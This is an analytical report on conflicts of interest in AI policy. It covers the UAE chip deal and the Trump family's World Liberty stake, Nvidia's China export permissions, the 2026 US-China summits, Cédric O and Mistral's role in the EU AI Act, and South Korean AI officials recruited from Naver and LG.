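The most serious allegation about the UAE deal concerns the president's family. The Trumps and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, helped found World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, an investment firm backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of the company for $500 million. Trump family entities received $187 million of the first payment.

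MGX separately used World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. World Liberty keeps the interest on the money that backs these tokens, which at 4 percent would be $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the tokens. World Liberty announced the investment on May 1, 2025, two weeks before the chip deal.

Critics in Congress called the payments corrupt. World Liberty said the investment had nothing to do with chips and that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in it. Trump said he had not known about the stake and that his sons handled the business. The White House denied that Witkoff had a conflict of interest. The Times examined the chip deal and the Binance transaction together and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

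| | Stake | Known part in the chip deal | Did the result favour the stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sheikh Tahnoon** | Chairs G42 and MGX | Led the UAE's effort to get the chips | Yes |
| **David Sacks** | Partner in a technology investment firm | Negotiated for the United States | Slightly |
| **Sam Altman** | OpenAI's data centre | OpenAI negotiated its own place; he was in the Gulf during Trump's visit | Yes |
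| **Elon Musk** | xAI, and his rivalry with OpenAI | Reportedly objected to officials and G42 | No |
| **Trump and Witkoff families** | World Liberty | Trump approved the deal; Witkoff reportedly supported it | Yes, if the Emirati money depended on it, which World Liberty denies |

Trump had other reasons to approve the sale. He disliked Biden's export limits, wanted Gulf money for American factories and data centres, and feared that Huawei would fill any gap. The UAE had promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

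Saudi Arabia is a rough comparison for the UAE, since nobody has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The equal treatment suggests that the UAE didn't need the World Liberty investment to get those chips. But the Trump family has business in Saudi Arabia too, and the comparison covers only these two licences, not the much larger number of chips promised to the UAE.

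The government would therefore probably have sold chips to the UAE even without these private stakes, but it is much less certain that it would have promised so many so soon. The Times reported that some officials had wanted tighter limits. Records of their proposals would be the best evidence of what the government might otherwise have done.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Jensen Huang owns more than 3 percent of Nvidia, so when the company is worth over $4 trillion, a 1 percent rise in its share price makes him more than $1 billion richer. He advised Trump informally throughout 2025 but did not join the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) until March 2026.

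The dispute began with the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet Biden's rules on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell it there, which effectively stopped exports. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for unsold stock and orders it had committed to. The administration then changed course several times.

| Date | Huang's contact with Trump | What followed | Effect on Nvidia |
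|---|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago | The H20 licence requirement, within days | Lost sales |
| **July 2025** | White House meeting | A promise of H20 licences | Gained access |
| **August 2025** | White House meeting | Licences, in return for 15 percent of revenue from the sales | Gained access, at a price |
| **October 2025** | Nvidia sought approval to sell newer Blackwell chips | Trump did not offer them to Xi | No gain |
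| **December 2025** | White House meeting | Permission to sell the stronger H200, with 25 percent for the government | Gained access, at a price |
| **May 2026** | Trip to Beijing with Trump | No announced change in chip controls | No gain |
| **November 2026** | Huang had just resigned | New limits on remote access to chips | Probably lost sales |

After the April dinner, NPR reported that Trump had dropped the planned restriction, but about a week later Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed it. An account that included only the dinner and the July decision would overstate how much influence Huang's access gave him.

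The meetings in July, August and December came within days of decisions that helped Nvidia. The timing suggests that the meetings influenced the decisions, but presidents also meet executives because a decision about their company is near. The August meeting is stronger evidence of influence than the others because Trump himself said that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and Huang had negotiated him down to 15.

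Trade talks also help explain the July reversal. China had restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that American carmakers and weapons companies need. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 decision to an agreement on rare-earth magnets. Trump might have allowed the sales for that reason even without Huang's visit.

The revenue terms also gave the US government a financial reason to approve sales that its security officials may oppose. If ten Chinese companies each bought 75,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000, they would spend $22.5 billion, of which the government would receive about $5.6 billion. Nobody in the Commerce Department would personally receive the money, so ethics law does not cover this incentive. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and for the H200 the administration planned to collect its share as an import tariff when the chips passed through the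 United States on their way from Taiwan.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that China will develop AI with or without Nvidia, and that the United States is better off if Chinese engineers write software for American chips. Programs written for Nvidia's software are hard to move to another company's chips. He says an export ban gives Huawei a protected market and the money to catch up. Lutnick made a cruder version of this argument in July 2025, saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted" to American technology.

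Amodei argues that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, so selling them chips speeds up work on models that compete with American ones and that China's military could use. In January 2026 he compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had made a more measured case against selling the H20 in July 2025. They warned that the chip was very good at running models that reason at length, though weaker at training them.

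Selling Nvidia chips to China could help Chinese AI developers now and hold back Chinese chipmakers later. The disagreement is largely about how soon Huawei could make enough good chips to replace Nvidia's. If that takes two years, a ban gains little time and shuts Nvidia out of a market, but if it takes ten, a ban could keep Chinese developers short of computing power while AI is advancing very quickly.

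The evidence since then favours Amodei on the value of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas Nvidia chips entirely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But officials have reason to praise American technology, and Huang could reply that Chinese chipmakers would be even further behind if Nvidia had kept selling.

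Each company's argument suits its own interests. Nvidia would benefit from Chinese dependence on its software even if the United States did not. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that give away capable models, and it might pay less for chips if Chinese companies couldn't buy them.

Anthropic has also accepted costs for its position. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which it said would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Amodei made the North Korea comparison two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Companies rarely gain commercially from insulting a major investor and supplier, so conviction probably explains much of Anthropic's position. Huang may be sincere too, but he has had fewer occasions to show it by acting against Nvidia's commercial interests.

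### Who corrected whom

Chip exports should be a good test of whether rival executives correct each other's advice. Officials heard both arguments, but the clearest correction came from inside the government. Before Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, he said they might discuss Blackwell chips. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had persuaded Trump not to offer the chips.

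The deal from that meeting still helped Nvidia a little. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. Any administration would have asked for that commitment, and it also benefited Nvidia's competitors.

Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks later. Bloomberg reported that officials had been swayed by the idea that Huawei already sold comparable systems. Critics made the good counterargument that Huawei could make only a small number of them, but they did not prevail. This is evidence against the prediction that opposed interests will correct a one-sided claim, but only weak evidence, because Huang could see the president far more easily than Amodei could.

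Of the three episodes, this is the one in which an executive's private stake is most likely to have changed policy. Huang had an obvious stake and took part, and in 2025 policy mostly moved his way. Some officials favoured a different policy until Trump overruled them, which is one of the better signs of distortion. The main doubt is whether Trump wanted the sales anyway, as a trade concession and a source of revenue.

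### Chips that did not ship

Nvidia gained much less from these permissions than the headlines suggested. The administration had promised H20 licences but not yet issued any when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over possible security flaws in the chip. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had offended Chinese leaders. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

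The H200 met similar resistance. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had arrived by the May summit. A US trade official said in July that very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry.

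Beijing's refusal limits the harm that Huang's advice could have done, but it doesn't show that the advice had no influence on Washington. It also weakens the advice, because Chinese companies cannot become dependent on chips that their government keeps out. Huang's supporters could reply that Beijing learned from the April ban not to rely on American suppliers, but China had been trying to replace foreign chips for a decade before that.

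### The rule of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule addresses the weakness in counting racks because it applies based on who uses the chips as well as where they are. It could reduce Nvidia's sales to data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

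A company that firmly controlled export policy would have stopped such a rule, but Nvidia was unusually weak that week. AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reported that Huang had resigned on November 12. The affair was with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. US intelligence agencies had concluded that she was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to New York Times reporting cited by Mollman (2026) in *Trump calls for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia faces new scrutiny*.

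The idea for the rule predated the scandal, though the scandal may have sped up the rule. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January 2026 by a large bipartisan majority. Commerce officials had probably started work on the rule before Huang resigned, since it would have taken time to write. Dated drafts would show whether the scandal made the rule stricter.

Democrats in Congress are asking whether Nvidia influenced the federal investigation of Megaspeed. Nvidia reportedly told investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given it permission to contact them. The Commerce Department told Mollman that Kessler had not authorised this in advance. Any special treatment would be a favour to one company in an enforcement case, which differs from persuading a president about export policy.

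Trump publicly asked for Huang's return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026). *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (PBS News, 2026) quotes Trump as saying the board had done "what we wanted them to do". Lawmakers are also examining Nvidia's reported $25 million contribution to Trump's White House ballroom, according to *Trump's Jensen Huang Intervention Faces Scrutiny Over NVIDIA's Reported $25M Ballroom Contribution* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The donation could have bought goodwill, but Trump had his own reason to want Huang back, since he is relying on AI for economic growth. The episode suggests that influence runs in both directions, because an executive who owes his job partly to the president may find it harder to give him unwelcome advice.

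### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that before the first meeting, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of stealing frontier AI from American companies on an "industrial scale". OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints in February. This is the closest match between what AI companies wanted and what US officials said around the summits. It shows that officials took up the companies' complaint, but it doesn't show that the complaint shaped any agreement with China.

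Huang and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, travelled to Beijing in May. Officials discussed shared safety standards without agreeing on any, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up, according to Stan. If that is right, Huang's presence did not help Nvidia in the talks, though he could have raised chips with Trump during the trip. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind.

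Many more executives attended the state dinner in Washington on September 24. The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026) named Altman, Musk, Huang, Cook, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Lisa Su of AMD, among others. The Star's *Xi-Trump summit drew Chinese CEOs* (2026) reported 134 guests, only 19 of them from the Chinese delegation. The guest list shows whom Trump wanted to honour or impress, but not whether any guest influenced what the governments agreed.

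The order of events suggests that the dinner had little to do with the proposal. Bessent said on September 20 that the United States had already proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other when an AI problem became a matter of national security. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders sat down. An executive could have suggested the idea to Bessent earlier, but there is no public evidence that one did.

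Xi and Trump sounded further apart on AI than their officials did. Xi said AI should always remain under human control, while Trump posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Both governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

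The channel requires very little of AI companies. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Those details could matter to developers, because a company that had to report every serious failure to its government, which might then tell China, would worry about revealing secrets to competitors. The decision to have a channel at all hardly affects anyone's profits, but a developer advising on the reporting threshold would have a conflict of interest.

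Bessent had also said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Such assessments could benefit American developers if they slowed Chinese competitors just as much. The talks could also give Congress a reason to require such tests in the United States, which most American developers would like less.

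### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

After the November meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI risks and for human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. The pledge may be real but less definite than Bessent made it sound.

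The agreement also builds on earlier diplomacy. The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI risks in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because Biden reached a similar agreement with different advisers and a different relationship with the industry, Trump's dinner guests are unlikely to be the reason for this one.

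Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Many of the executives would profit if there were no such rules, but Trump had opposed them since the start of his term, and other governments would have struggled to agree on any.

Nearly every executive at the summits had a stake in US relations with China. Their attendance is documented, but there is no record that they took part in the AI talks. The results were mild enough to suit most of them, though chip policy moved against Nvidia just before the Shenzhen meeting. The governments would probably have agreed to much the same things without the executives there. That judgment would change if messages or briefing papers showed that a company had proposed wording that later appeared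 in the texts. Such documents would most likely come from the negotiations over how the incident channel works.

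## France, Mistral and the EU AI Act

Cédric O ran digital policy as a minister in the French government from March 2019 to May 2022. He co-founded Mistral, now France's best-known AI developer, in April 2023, so he had no stake in the company while in office. He held his shares through his consultancy and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a hearing at which he testified under oath. During those ten months, the European Union decided what its AI Act would require of companies like Mistral, and France led the resistance to the strictest proposals.

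### What the ethics authority allowed

For three years after leaving office, a French minister who wants paid work in a company must first ask the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), which can refuse or set conditions. The authority also checks whether the job would be a criminal offence. It is an offence for former ministers to work for, advise or invest in a company that they supervised, signed contracts with or helped make decisions about in the previous three years. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a €200,000 fine. These rules apply after ministers leave office, unlike the US waivers that let David Sacks keep investments while in office.

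HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) approved O's plan to open a consultancy, with three main conditions:

- He could not work for or invest in a company he had dealt with as a minister in any of those ways.
- He could not work for or lobby the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until May 20, 2025.
- He could not lobby ministers or ministerial advisers who had served alongside him until three years after they stopped working together.

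Critics have described these conditions as stricter than they were. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, wrote that the authority had forbidden O to own shares in technology companies, and Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* repeated the claim. The opinion contains no such ban and only "suggests" that he consult the authority before taking a digital company as a client or buying a stake in one.

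The authority published later opinions on other jobs O wanted, but apparently none on Mistral. If he never asked for one, he ignored a suggestion and may also have broken a rule, because any new professional activity required a new opinion and co-founding a company arguably goes beyond consulting.

The authority did refuse him once. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) barred him from the board of Atos, an IT company, because his office had given its views on state subsidies for the company. His office could not have had such dealings with a company founded after he left. The criminal rule is designed to stop companies from rewarding past favours, and it does little about a former minister whose value lies in his contacts.

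The lobbying conditions were meant to deal with that, but they didn't name the president or any EU institution. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in summer 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. So he could apparently lobby the European Commission about a law his former ministry was negotiating, but calling that ministry on Mistral's behalf would have broken his conditions. Corporate Europe Observatory says he had an outsized influence on France's position, but it doesn't document any such call.

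It also cites a report that the shares earned him €23 million. "Earned" is probably misleading, since Mistral is not publicly traded and the figure looks like an estimate of the shares' value. Investors valued the company at about €2 billion in December 2023, which would make his stake a little over 1 percent. By May 2026 the valuation was €12 billion, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). If he kept his stake, it could have grown to several times its earlier value, though new investors will have reduced his percentage.

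In the Senate on December 20, 2023, Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of trying to weaken the Act. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that France spoke for the general interest and that preventing conflicts of interest was the authority's job. The authority confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on O (Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024)), but no outcome is public.

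In February 2026 a member of parliament described the case, without naming O, to the authority's president, Jean Maïa. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, and that a new inspection plan was meant to help. Enforcement matters because the authority allows 75 percent of moves with conditions and blocks fewer than 10 percent.

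### The generative AI committee

On September 19, 2023, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee on generative AI and gave it six months to propose changes to France's national AI strategy. Its leaders were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. The other 13 members included Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive; Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; Joëlle Barral, a scientific director at Google; and Bernard Charlès, who ran the software company Dassault Systèmes. The committee also included academics, a law professor and a trade union official, so its membership was much broader than that of Trump's PCAST.

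O was also on the committee. The government's announcement, Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (2023), calls him a "consultant" and former minister and does not mention Mistral, so a reader would have counted one person from Mistral on the committee instead of two. Borne had been a minister alongside O, so his conditions barred him from lobbying her. Accepting her invitation to give advice isn't lobbying, but it gave him access to an office that he could not approach for Mistral.

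The committee probably had little effect on the AI Act, because it dealt with national strategy and its proposals were not due until about three months after the EU reached a deal. Its company members would also have been unlikely to correct one another on the main dispute in Brussels, which was whether to impose duties on the models themselves. Meta and Mistral both gave away open-weight models, so they had similar reasons to oppose those duties.

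### Regulating models or uses

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by how people use it. A system that screens job applicants would face strict rules, and a spam filter almost none. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made that approach look incomplete, because thousands of products can run on one general-purpose model. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put binding duties on the developers of such models.

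By autumn, negotiators were working on a tiered version with stricter rules for more powerful models. In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against it under pressure from their AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish a data sheet on each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Developers would face no penalties at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that sanctions could follow only after systematic breaches and an assessment of their impact. A parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war".

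The three governments argued that the risks lie in applications, not in the technology. O made the same argument to the French parliament in May 2026, saying that nobody regulates hammers, only hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was questioning him, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. A more practical objection is that if a model can help someone build a weapon, a rule that applies only to companies using the model in their products may come too late, and those companies may be unable to fix the problem.

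### Did O change his mind?

As a minister in 2022, O told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant having different rules from the United States. In June 2023 he helped start an open letter, eventually signed by 150 companies, warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as a reversal.

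O told the hearing that his positions had not changed "one iota". He said he had always thought Europe too fearful of innovation, that the original Act was balanced, and that the provisions he objected to appeared only in September 2023. The first two claims are compatible with what he said in New York, because someone can want strict rules on risky uses and none on models. He also said he regretted the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk uses, including those involving children. This is some evidence that his views are sincere, because those rules would burden his new company, which sells educational AI to parents.

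His date is wrong, or at least incomplete, since both the Parliament's vote and his own letter came in June. In May 2022, just before he left office, France was chairing the negotiations between EU governments and proposed duties for general-purpose AI. The chair drafts compromises for all the governments, so the text may not have reflected his views. Still, a statement from before April 2023 in which he opposed regulating models would help his case more than anything he has said since. He offered to send the hearing some quotations.

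### What Mistral won and lost

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All general-purpose models** | Binding duties, including checks on fundamental rights | Codes of conduct and published data sheets | Binding duties on documentation, copyright and a summary of training data |
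| **The most powerful models** | Same duties | Same codes | Also testing, risk reduction, security and reports of serious incidents |
| **Penalties** | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. Mistral's first model had 7 billion parameters. If the company trained it on 2 trillion word fragments, the training took about 8 × 10²² operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met the threshold, though Google's largest model had probably crossed it too.

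Mistral therefore escaped the heaviest duties at first, and the Act also exempts open models below the threshold from most of the documentation requirements. Mensch called the final version "perfectly manageable for us". But his side lost the main argument, because the Act regulates models themselves and enforces its rules with fines.

Mistral opposed the threshold even though, in 2023, the threshold raised costs for OpenAI and Google and spared Mistral. This suggests that Mistral did not want only to hurt its competitors, though it may have expected to cross the threshold soon itself. In 2026, O explained the opposition by saying that Mistral could afford to comply but small start-ups could not. He overstated the burden when he said that developers above the threshold must ask for authorisation. They must notify the Commission, but they do not need its permission to release a model.

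### Would France have taken the same side without him?

O held shares in Mistral and took part in the policy debate, both as the company's lobbyist and as a member of Borne's committee, though there is no public record of him helping to write the French position. Policy moved partly in a direction that favored his financial interest.

Industrial policy would explain much of France's position even without O. France wanted a European competitor to the American developers, whoever owned its shares. Its public investment bank had invested in both of Mistral's first two funding rounds, so the state had its own stake in the company (Electron Libre, *The BPI's opaque dual investment in Mistral AI*). France also pushed for looser limits on police use of biometric identification, according to Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Those looser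 limits would have done little for Mistral. In January 2026, nearly two years after O stopped advising the company, France was still looking for allies to make deeper changes to the Act (Bertuzzi 2026, *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes*).

The agreement of Germany and Italy is even better evidence, because O's shares in Mistral cannot explain it. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, which met ministers and senior officials 12 times between June and November 2023 and argued for regulating only applications. Italy signed the paper without having a developer as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha.

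I don't think industrial policy clears Mistral itself, though. A government that wants a national champion has to learn which rules would badly hurt it, and the obvious way is to ask the company. Mistral had 22 employees and was little more than two months old when it met the head of the Commission's digital department. If it exaggerated the burden of binding duties, France may have fought for weaker rules than it would have wanted with better information. Mensch's relaxed reaction to the final Act is consistent with exaggeration, but also with Mistral having just won the changes it needed.

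In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. That seems unlikely to me, because the sum was small next to the hundreds of millions Mistral had already raised, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules. But the deal weakened the claim that helping Mistral would make Europe independent of American companies.

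O's own shares, then, probably changed little. Mistral's access may have changed more, particularly how hard France fought in November 2023.

### The code of practice and the Act in 2026

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties. The arrangement is similar in form to what the three governments had asked for, except that developers can be fined for breaching those duties.

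The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claimed in 2025 that large technology companies had more access to the drafting of the code than others and had weakened the rules. The Commission denied the claim about access (Euronews, 2025). Companies complained that the drafts were too restrictive, and publishers complained that they conflicted with copyright law. The code was due in early May and came out in July.

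Outsiders can check some of this because the Commission published successive drafts. The third draft, for example, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks they might consider. The change helped every developer, but the drafts don't show who asked for it, and some experts had their own doubts about whether such harms belonged in a chapter on catastrophic risks.

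Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta had lobbied against the second draft, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, so its refusal suggests that it did not get all it wanted.

Even after signing, Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 of "marketing fear" to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026)). He could be right about their incentives, but Mistral is one of the companies trying to catch up, so he has an obvious interest in making the accusation.

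The same month, the European Parliament approved a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*). The best-known change postpones the duties for high-risk uses, the part of the Act that O says he supports. The delay therefore helps companies that put AI into sensitive products more than it helps those that train the largest models.

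The EU chose stricter rules for scientific advice on those models than France had used for its committee. Article 68 of the Act creates a panel of experts who can warn the Commission's AI Office about dangerous models. They must be independent of every AI provider and publicly declare their interests. Mensch, LeCun and Barral could not have served while working for their companies, and O's shares would very probably have excluded him too. The panel may lose some first-hand knowledge of how companies train models, but the AI Office can demand information directly from developers and fine them for giving false answers.

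## South Korean officials recruited from competing AI companies

In June 2025, South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, recruited two of his most important AI officials from rival companies. Ha Jung-woo came from Naver, the country's largest internet company, and Bae Kyung-hoon came from LG AI Research, part of the LG industrial group. Both gave up their jobs to work full-time for the government. By August, both former employers had won places in a state competition, run by Bae's ministry, to build a national AI model.

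### Posts and powers

Lee appointed Ha on June 15, 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI* (2025). At Naver, Ha had led development of the HyperCLOVA language models and had argued early for "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have its own models. As senior secretary, he advised the president and chaired the council where the vice ministers in charge of AI coordinate their work, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

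Bae had more direct power as minister of science, because his ministry funds research, writes the detailed rules under the country's AI law and runs the model competition. Lee nominated him on June 23, and he became minister on July 17, after a parliamentary committee adopted the report on his hearing with support from both parties. He later became deputy prime minister as well.

Ha resigned in April 2026 to run for parliament and lost the by-election in June to Han Dong-hoon, a former justice minister. On August 30 Lee named Ha full-time vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body Ha had helped launch (Kim, 2026, *하정우, 국가AI전략위 상근부위원장으로*). Lee gave Ha's old post to a lawmaker who had worked at Google.

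### What the ethics rules required

South Korean law sets a fixed threshold for officials' shareholdings, while US law often relies on judgment. According to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Blind Stock Trusts*, senior officials whose shares total more than 30 million won (about $20,000) must sell them or put them in a blind trust within two months of taking office. Shares owned by spouses, parents and children count toward the total. Officials can keep shares only if a committee rules that the shares are unrelated to their job.

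In a blind trust, a financial institution manages an official's assets without telling the official what it does with them. The official still knows which shares went in at the start, so the institution normally has to sell those within 60 days. It can get more time if nobody wants to buy them, which happens with shares in private companies.

David Sacks kept AI investments because the White House considered them a small part of his fortune. A Korean official could not have used that argument to keep shares, but the Korean rule applies to shares, and executives often hold other assets. Han Seong-sook, a former Naver chief executive who joined the cabinet in 2025, planned to sell Naver shares worth 2.3 billion won. Asia Business Daily's *Hansung Sook to Sell All Naver Shares Upon Taking Office* lists options worth another 25.4 billion won separately from her declared assets.

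A second law, in force since 2022, requires officials who have a private connection to a decision, such as one on a grant or contract, to report it and ask to step aside. The connections include any organisation where the official worked in the previous two years, so the law covered Ha's link to Naver and Bae's to LG. A superior can still let the official continue, for example if nobody else can do the work. The law also exempts work on statutes and presidential decrees that apply to the public at large.

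There seems to be no public record of either man recusing himself from the competition. Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* shows that Bae already faced questions about LG's likely entry before he took office. A science minister can't sensibly avoid his ministry's main AI programme altogether, but Bae could have left the criteria and the choice of teams to a deputy and published that arrangement.

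Their finances are easier to check than those of the American advisers. South Korea publishes senior officials' asset declarations every year, and in March 2026 it released 1,903 online. Asia Business Daily's *2026 Asset Disclosure* (2026) reports that Bae declared 4.37 billion won (about $2.9 million), but it mentions no LG shares. Ha declared about 4.4 billion won when he left office, including some securities.

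### Ha's shares in Upstage

Most of the argument about Ha concerned Upstage, a start-up that he had advised on AI education since 2021 with Naver's permission. Upstage paid him with 10,000 shares that would vest over six years.

According to DigitalToday's *Upstage says Ha Jung-woo share return followed contractual procedure*, Ha put the 5,556 shares that were fully his into a blind trust when he joined the government. On August 11, 2025, he returned the other 4,444 to Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, for 100 won each, or about $300 in total. Upstage shares were trading privately at around 70,000 won each, so the returned shares would have been worth 311 million won, more than $200,000.

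Hong Jong-ki, a lawyer close to Han Dong-hoon, suspected that Kim was holding the shares for Ha to reclaim later. Upstage replied that its contract required the return at that price and allowed the company to use the shares only to recruit and pay staff. I think the company's explanation is more likely, because start-ups commonly take back shares from people who leave early, and Ha had not yet earned these. The suspicion would be much more plausible if Ha received Upstage shares again after leaving government.

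The timing is a better criticism. The ministry chose Upstage for the competition on August 4, a week before Ha returned the shares. He was within the two-month deadline, but he still had a stake in one of the winners when it was chosen. If being chosen raised the share price by 10 percent, his 5,556 shares would have gained about 39 million won, under $30,000. That is less than 1 percent of the wealth he later declared, so it seems a weak motive for rigging a national programme. Still, an official could avoid the question by selling before the decision or taking no part in it.

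Upstage also received 560 billion won (about $370 million) from a government-backed fund. Han called the investment a serious conflict of interest because Ha was still the president's AI secretary. By June 2026 Kim was saying that Ha no longer owned any shares. Whether Ha had a stake when the fund decided to invest depends on when the trust sold his shares.

Both sides in this dispute had a stake in it. Han was running against Ha, and Upstage was preparing to list its shares. In *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy* (Jun, 2026), a banker said that Upstage's place in the competition was a key support for its valuation.

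### The competition

The government wanted models that Korean companies had developed themselves. In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams to receive money, data and computing power, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. Upstage was the only start-up, and the others belonged to large companies or their subsidiaries.

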